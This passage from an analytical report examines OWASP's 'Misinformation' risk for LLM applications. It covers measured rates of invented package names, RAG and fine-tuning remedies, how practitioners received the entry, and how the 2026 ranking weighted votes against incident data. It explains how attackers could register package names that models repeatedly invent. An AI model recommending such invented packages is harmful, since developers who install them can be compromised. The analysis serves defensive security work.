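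Spracklen and colleagues found rates of 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4, far below Lanyado's. The two studies are hard to compare because Spracklen and colleagues calculated the share of recommended packages that were invented, while Lanyado did not clearly explain what his percentages measured. In his earlier work he had counted questions that produced at least one invented package, which gives a higher figure whenever an answer recommends several packages. He also included Go and .NET, where he found many invented packages.

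An attacker needs invented package names that come up repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. Comparing several answers, the measure OWASP dropped in 2025, would therefore miss a large share of the invented names.

The newest figures are Churilov's, revised in November 2026. He gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names against the live registries.

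| Study | Models | Sample | Rate of invented packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado | 4 | 47,803 questions, five languages | 22.2% to 64.5%, unit unclear |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16 | 576,000 code samples, two languages | 5.2% (commercial) and 21.7% (open-source) of packages |
| Churilov | 5 | 199,840 responses, two languages | 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions |

The best model in Churilov's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a rate of 3.63%, almost the same as the best in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at 3.59%. The improvement was among open models. DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.80%, within the range of the commercial models. Churilov did not test coding agents that can look packages up, which might do much better.

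All these rates depend on what counts as an invented package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier methods wrongly counted modules as invented when they come with the programming language and are therefore not in the registry. In Python this raised the measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov did not make that error, but his rates fell by about a fifth when he corrected others, mainly counting correct import names as invented because they differ from the package's name.

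Studies also disagree on whether newer models share their mistakes. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used real users' prompts and found 47 invented Python modules among the 403 that five newer models used, mostly as one-off errors. Churilov's much larger sample contained 104 names that all five of his models invented. Shared names are more useful to an attacker because a single registration can reach users of several companies' models, although registries block some of these names.

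Attackers do not seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names, and people had registered 25 of them within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect most of the others, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for malware.

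### Whether retrieval solves the problem

Spracklen and colleagues tested RAG as a remedy for invented packages. They built a database of statements about what the 20,000 most popular Python packages could do, and added the five most relevant statements to each prompt. They also had models check their own suggestions, and fine-tuned the models on answers without invented packages. The table gives the share of invented packages under each remedy.

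| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| RAG | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

RAG removed about a quarter of the inventions in one model and half in the other. Fine-tuning worked better, but it reduced the share of programming problems that DeepSeek solved on the first attempt from 51.4% to 25.3%, a drop few developers would accept.

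Later results for RAG are mixed. Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small open models in four programming languages, and it reduced the rate of invented packages in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. RAG was more useful when the researchers put fabricated package names into the prompts. In those tests, RAG and self-checking beat all the methods that only change how the model chooses its next word. The results may not carry over to larger models.

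OWASP's claim that RAG "helps mitigate the risk" is reasonable, but putting it first may give developers too much confidence. RAG works best when the right answer is in a document the company controls, as Air Canada's bereavement policy was. Package names have to be checked against a list of trusted packages. Spracklen and colleagues pointed out that checking only whether a name exists in the registry stops working as soon as an attacker registers it.

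### Missing bias and a missing attacker

OWASP names bias in the training data as a cause of misinformation, but none of its four examples plainly shows it. The ivermectin answer comes closest. ChatGPT may have described a debate because its training data contained so much argument about the drug, but Washington and Yilma recorded the answers without investigating their cause. A clearer example would be a health chatbot that describes a rash only as it looks on pale skin because most of its training data did. None of OWASP's eight preventive measures mentions bias either, so a developer learns that bias can cause misinformation but not how to recognize or reduce it.

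Only the package case needs an attacker. No one interfered when Moffatt and Schwartz asked ordinary questions and got false answers, or in Yilma's test. Even in the package case, the source OWASP cites does not describe a malicious attack, since Lanyado registered the name himself and left the package empty.

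## How practitioners received the change, and what the 2026 data showed

Most published descriptions of the new entry come from security companies, which sell products for the risks on OWASP's list and so have little reason to argue that a risk does not belong there. Few writers of any kind evaluated the new name, and descriptions of how it relates to the old one vary.

Fngi (2026) called the change a renaming in *Day 6｜OWASP LLM Top 10 對照 GCP Security 控制項*, published on a Taiwanese IT site on 6 August 2026. Fngi wrote that the focus had narrowed from users who trust the model too much to a model that produces and spreads false information. This describes the title accurately but omits that OWASP kept overreliance in the entry as something that worsens the harm.

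*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from the security company Invicti and dated 5 August 2026, describes the 2025 entry "mostly as a problem of users overly trusting fluent output" and calls that view too narrow now that models also control other software. The description fits Overreliance better than Misinformation, which puts the false output first.

Indusface, another security company, presented Misinformation as a risk in its own right that the 2025 edition "formally identified". Indusface's definition still uses language from the 2023 versions of LLM09, describing "nonsensical" content that appears "authoritative".

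Some material kept the old list. *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, an undated set of study notes, still has Overreliance in ninth place. According to its summary, Simpson's *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) explains model theft, which was tenth in 2023 and has not had its own entry since. The guide came out on 8 October 2026, two months after the third edition of the list.

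### Objections to the entry

Direct criticism of the new name is scarce, and the clearest complaint is about the old one. The study notes criticize OWASP for blurring the line between concrete application vulnerabilities and fundamental limitations of models. Their example is Overreliance, which they call "more a user behavior risk than a technical exploit".

The 2025 title addresses half of this complaint, because the software produces the misinformation. But it strengthens the other half, because a false answer looks like a quality defect, like a wrong departure time in a printed timetable, and a security team would not normally be responsible for that.

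Eric (2026), in *我從模型的不確定性開始理解 LLM 應用資安*, accepts that when a chatbot only answers questions, a mistake is usually a quality problem first, but he points out that the same mistake can cause a real incident once the chatbot can read customer data, send email or call other software. In his example, a customer service agent has a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount. The model may misunderstand a customer and issue a refund that nobody requested, or enter an unreasonable amount. Eric recommends that the company's server calculate the refundable amount from its own records, and that the customer confirm the refund on a trusted screen instead of in the chat.

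Eric's example shows that a wrong answer can become a security problem, but not that wrong answers need a separate entry. He connects the example to Excessive Agency, and his remedies limit what the model can do whether or not its answers are right.

Package hallucination is a better defense of the entry. The online reference page *Misinformation* points out that an adversary doesn't need to break the model, because its confident errors are predictable enough to exploit. The attacker only has to register a package name that the model tends to invent. The developer who installs the package is allowed to install packages, so tighter permissions would not necessarily help. "Vulnerability" is a fair description of this part of the entry. The objection seems right for the hedged answer about ivermectin and for Air Canada's chatbot, even though the airline had to pay.

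Another concern is that "misinformation" suggests an intention to deceive. Indusface replies that disinformation requires intent, while a model that misinforms is usually "behaving exactly as designed". This distinction is sound and agrees with OWASP's definition. But Indusface also calls the confusion a common misunderstanding, which is a small sign that the title is unclear without explanation.

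The new title could also hide the user's part in the harm. The 2025 text does discuss overreliance, and about half of its preventive measures are aimed at users. Invicti even read the entry as mainly about users' trust. But people who see only the ten titles, as in a slide or a compliance checklist, are more likely to miss the user's part, because the word "Misinformation" doesn't refer to how staff use the output.

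### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

OWASP (2026) dates the third edition to 3 August 2026. Steve Wilson led it with Rock Lambros, the contributor who had linked the 2025 title to people's growing dependence on LLMs. Wilson is also an executive at the security company Exabeam, and Constantin (2026) advises reading his comments on the list with both roles in mind.

Hundreds of practitioners voted on the risks, as before. This time the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

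Practitioners ranked Misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, the largest gap between the two rankings for any entry. This table uses invented ranks to show the effect of the weights. It averages the ranks, which is only one possible method.

| Risk | Rank in the vote (invented) | Rank by incidents (invented) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |
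| Risk B | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 2 | 7.25 |

Misinformation's weighted average is 7.25 (three quarters of 9 plus one quarter of 2). The lowest average ranks highest, so Misinformation overtakes the other two risks even though practitioners considered it the least serious. With equal weights, its average would be 5.5 and it would probably rank even higher.

OWASP probably used a different calculation. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but eleventh or lower on incidents alone, so its weighted average rank would be at least 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure finished second overall, behind prompt injection, and Invicti reports full agreement between the vote and the incident data on it. If that means it ranked second in both, its average would be 2, which would have put it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, in which case a large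 enough lead in the vote could have kept prompt injection first.

Misinformation ranked seventh, two places higher than in 2025. It passed Improper Output Handling, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and System Prompt Leakage, which OWASP renamed Hidden Context Exposure. But Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth, passing Misinformation.

Misinformation is officially LLM07:2026, but some secondary accounts have the rank wrong. TechFeed's Japanese summary calls it LLM08, and ReversingLabs lists misinformation sixth and unbounded consumption seventh, reversing the official order. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* has the order right. OWASP's own landing page for the list could also mislead readers. When Eric checked it on 12 August, it still showed the 2025 edition and included a statement that there was no newer version.

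### What the vote suggests about practitioners

The 2026 vote is the strongest evidence of how practitioners regard the risk because it reflects the judgment of hundreds of people, not just those who write about the list. The entry ranked ninth in both 2023 and 2025, and it was near the bottom of the vote again in 2026. Renaming it does not seem to have made practitioners more worried about it, and its rise apparently came from the incidents.

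Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the low vote to practitioners' habit of thinking about attackers, whereas a wrong answer often does harm without one. Invicti, another security company, thinks many teams still judge the risk by how people used LLMs in the past, when a wrong answer usually stayed in a chat window. Both explanations assume that the voters underestimated the risk. The voters may instead have shared the view, expressed in the study notes, that false output is real and common but mostly somebody else's job, which would make a low vote on a list of security risks reasonable.

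The gap did not attract much attention either. OWASP (2026) announced the new edition again on 2 September with comments from five companies, and neither the announcement nor the comments mentioned misinformation. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said companies should start with Excessive Agency, where the vote and the incidents agreed. Of the seven people ReversingLabs quoted besides Wilson, only Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, discussed misinformation.

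### The 2026 definition and overreliance

OWASP also widened the definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports the new definition as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The 2025 definition covered only false or misleading information that appeared credible, and OWASP listed incomplete information only as a cause.

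A workflow accepts whatever passes its checks and cannot judge credibility as a person would. If a payment program requires an amount between 0 and 500 dollars, a false amount of 480 dollars is "credible enough" and a false amount of 4,800 dollars is not. Whether an error counts as misinformation therefore depends partly on how the developer built the application, just as under the 2025 definition it depended partly on what readers knew.

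The *Misinformation* reference page defines overreliance as "a human or an automated pipeline treating that output as ground truth", which brings back an idea that OWASP had dropped. The 2023 entry covered "systems or people" that depend on LLMs, but the 2025 edition described overreliance only as something users do. A person decides whether to trust each answer and can become suspicious, whereas the developer of a pipeline decides once for all the answers, before the model has produced any of them. User training and warning labels don't help in a pipeline, so the developer has to add a check.

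Invicti gives an example of harm that occurs without anyone trusting the output too much. A company asks its coding assistant to look for problems in a codebase and file a ticket for each one. The assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. This is not Excessive Agency, because the assistant had permission to file tickets and needed it. It is also not Improper Output Handling if the ticket was ordinary text that the ticket system displayed correctly. The engineer followed OWASP's advice to check the output, and the harm was the time this took, as it was for the lawyers who searched for court cases ChatGPT had invented.

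Other cases are harder to classify. In its account of the new entry, OWASP wrote that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" when model output controls a decision or a tool. But it limited the list to models that are components of an application, and it has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for models that act. A refund that an agent issues by mistake could fall under Misinformation, Excessive Agency or the agentic list. The choice matters to anyone who counts incidents by category, though it may not matter to companies that only want to prevent the refund.

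The new remedies suit automated systems better than the old ones did. Infosecurity Magazine mentions requiring output to rest on authoritative, current sources and having the LLM verify claims before it acts. The second remedy is weak if the model checks its own work. In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, self-checking removed only a small share of the invented packages. Mend.io argues that the checker should come from a different model family than the writer, because models in the same family miss some of the same errors. Mend.io sells independent checking, but the test results are consistent with its argument.

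OWASP's general advice for 2026 is to assume that the model will be "fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. This works well for the refund agent, whose limits the company can set. It is less useful when a patient reads a wrong dose on a screen, because by then the application can no longer stop the error.

### What the incident data can support

The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and, Wilson told ReversingLabs, an AI-harm database. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular software products, which a vendor can usually repair, so a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund would rarely appear there. Such a case would fit much better in the AI-harm database, which probably supplied a large share of the misinformation incidents. Without it, the entry might have ranked much lower.

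The choice of database can therefore affect the result considerably. By early May 2026, Charlotin's database of court decisions was about a fifth as large as the set of incidents OWASP classified. There is no indication that OWASP used it, but if a harm database contained even part of such a collection, one type of error could push Misinformation toward the top. Errors that reach court are well documented because courts publish their decisions, while a company that loses a day's work to a false ticket has no reason to report it.

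Wilson said the project built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories. The results exclude 1,075 records, or 14%, that had too little detail. If news reports of harm are vaguer than vulnerability records, leaving them out could have reduced the count for Misinformation, though the opposite is also possible.

Sorting the rest required decisions that could change the ranking. A malicious package registered under an invented name fits both Misinformation and Supply Chain, and Eric's refund fits both Misinformation and Excessive Agency. Misinformation is also unusually broad, because many incidents with another main cause also involve a model error. A classifier that assigned each incident to every matching entry would count many more Misinformation incidents than one that chose only the main cause. If the classifiers were LLMs, their answers would also have needed the kind of checking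 that the Misinformation entry recommends.

OWASP also interprets high and low counts differently. It attributes the low count for prompt injection to teams' work on defense, which it says leaves fewer successful attacks to reach a public database. This is plausible, but victims may also fail to notice the attacks, or attackers may have found easier methods. For Misinformation, OWASP takes the high count as a sign that practitioners underestimated the risk. That may also be right, but the count could be high partly because wrong answers are easy to recognize and report, and because people use LLMs so much. Nobody can turn the number of incidents into a rate without knowing how many answers the models gave.

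According to ReversingLabs, Patel thinks the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Practitioners may also consider how bad an incident could be, which a count leaves out. Moffatt's lost refund and the theft of a million customer records would each count as one incident. The incident record can show how often failures without an attacker appear in these databases, but not how much they cost, so Mend.io goes too far when it writes that the record shows them to be "the most expensive failures." OWASP would need figures for losses to support that claim.
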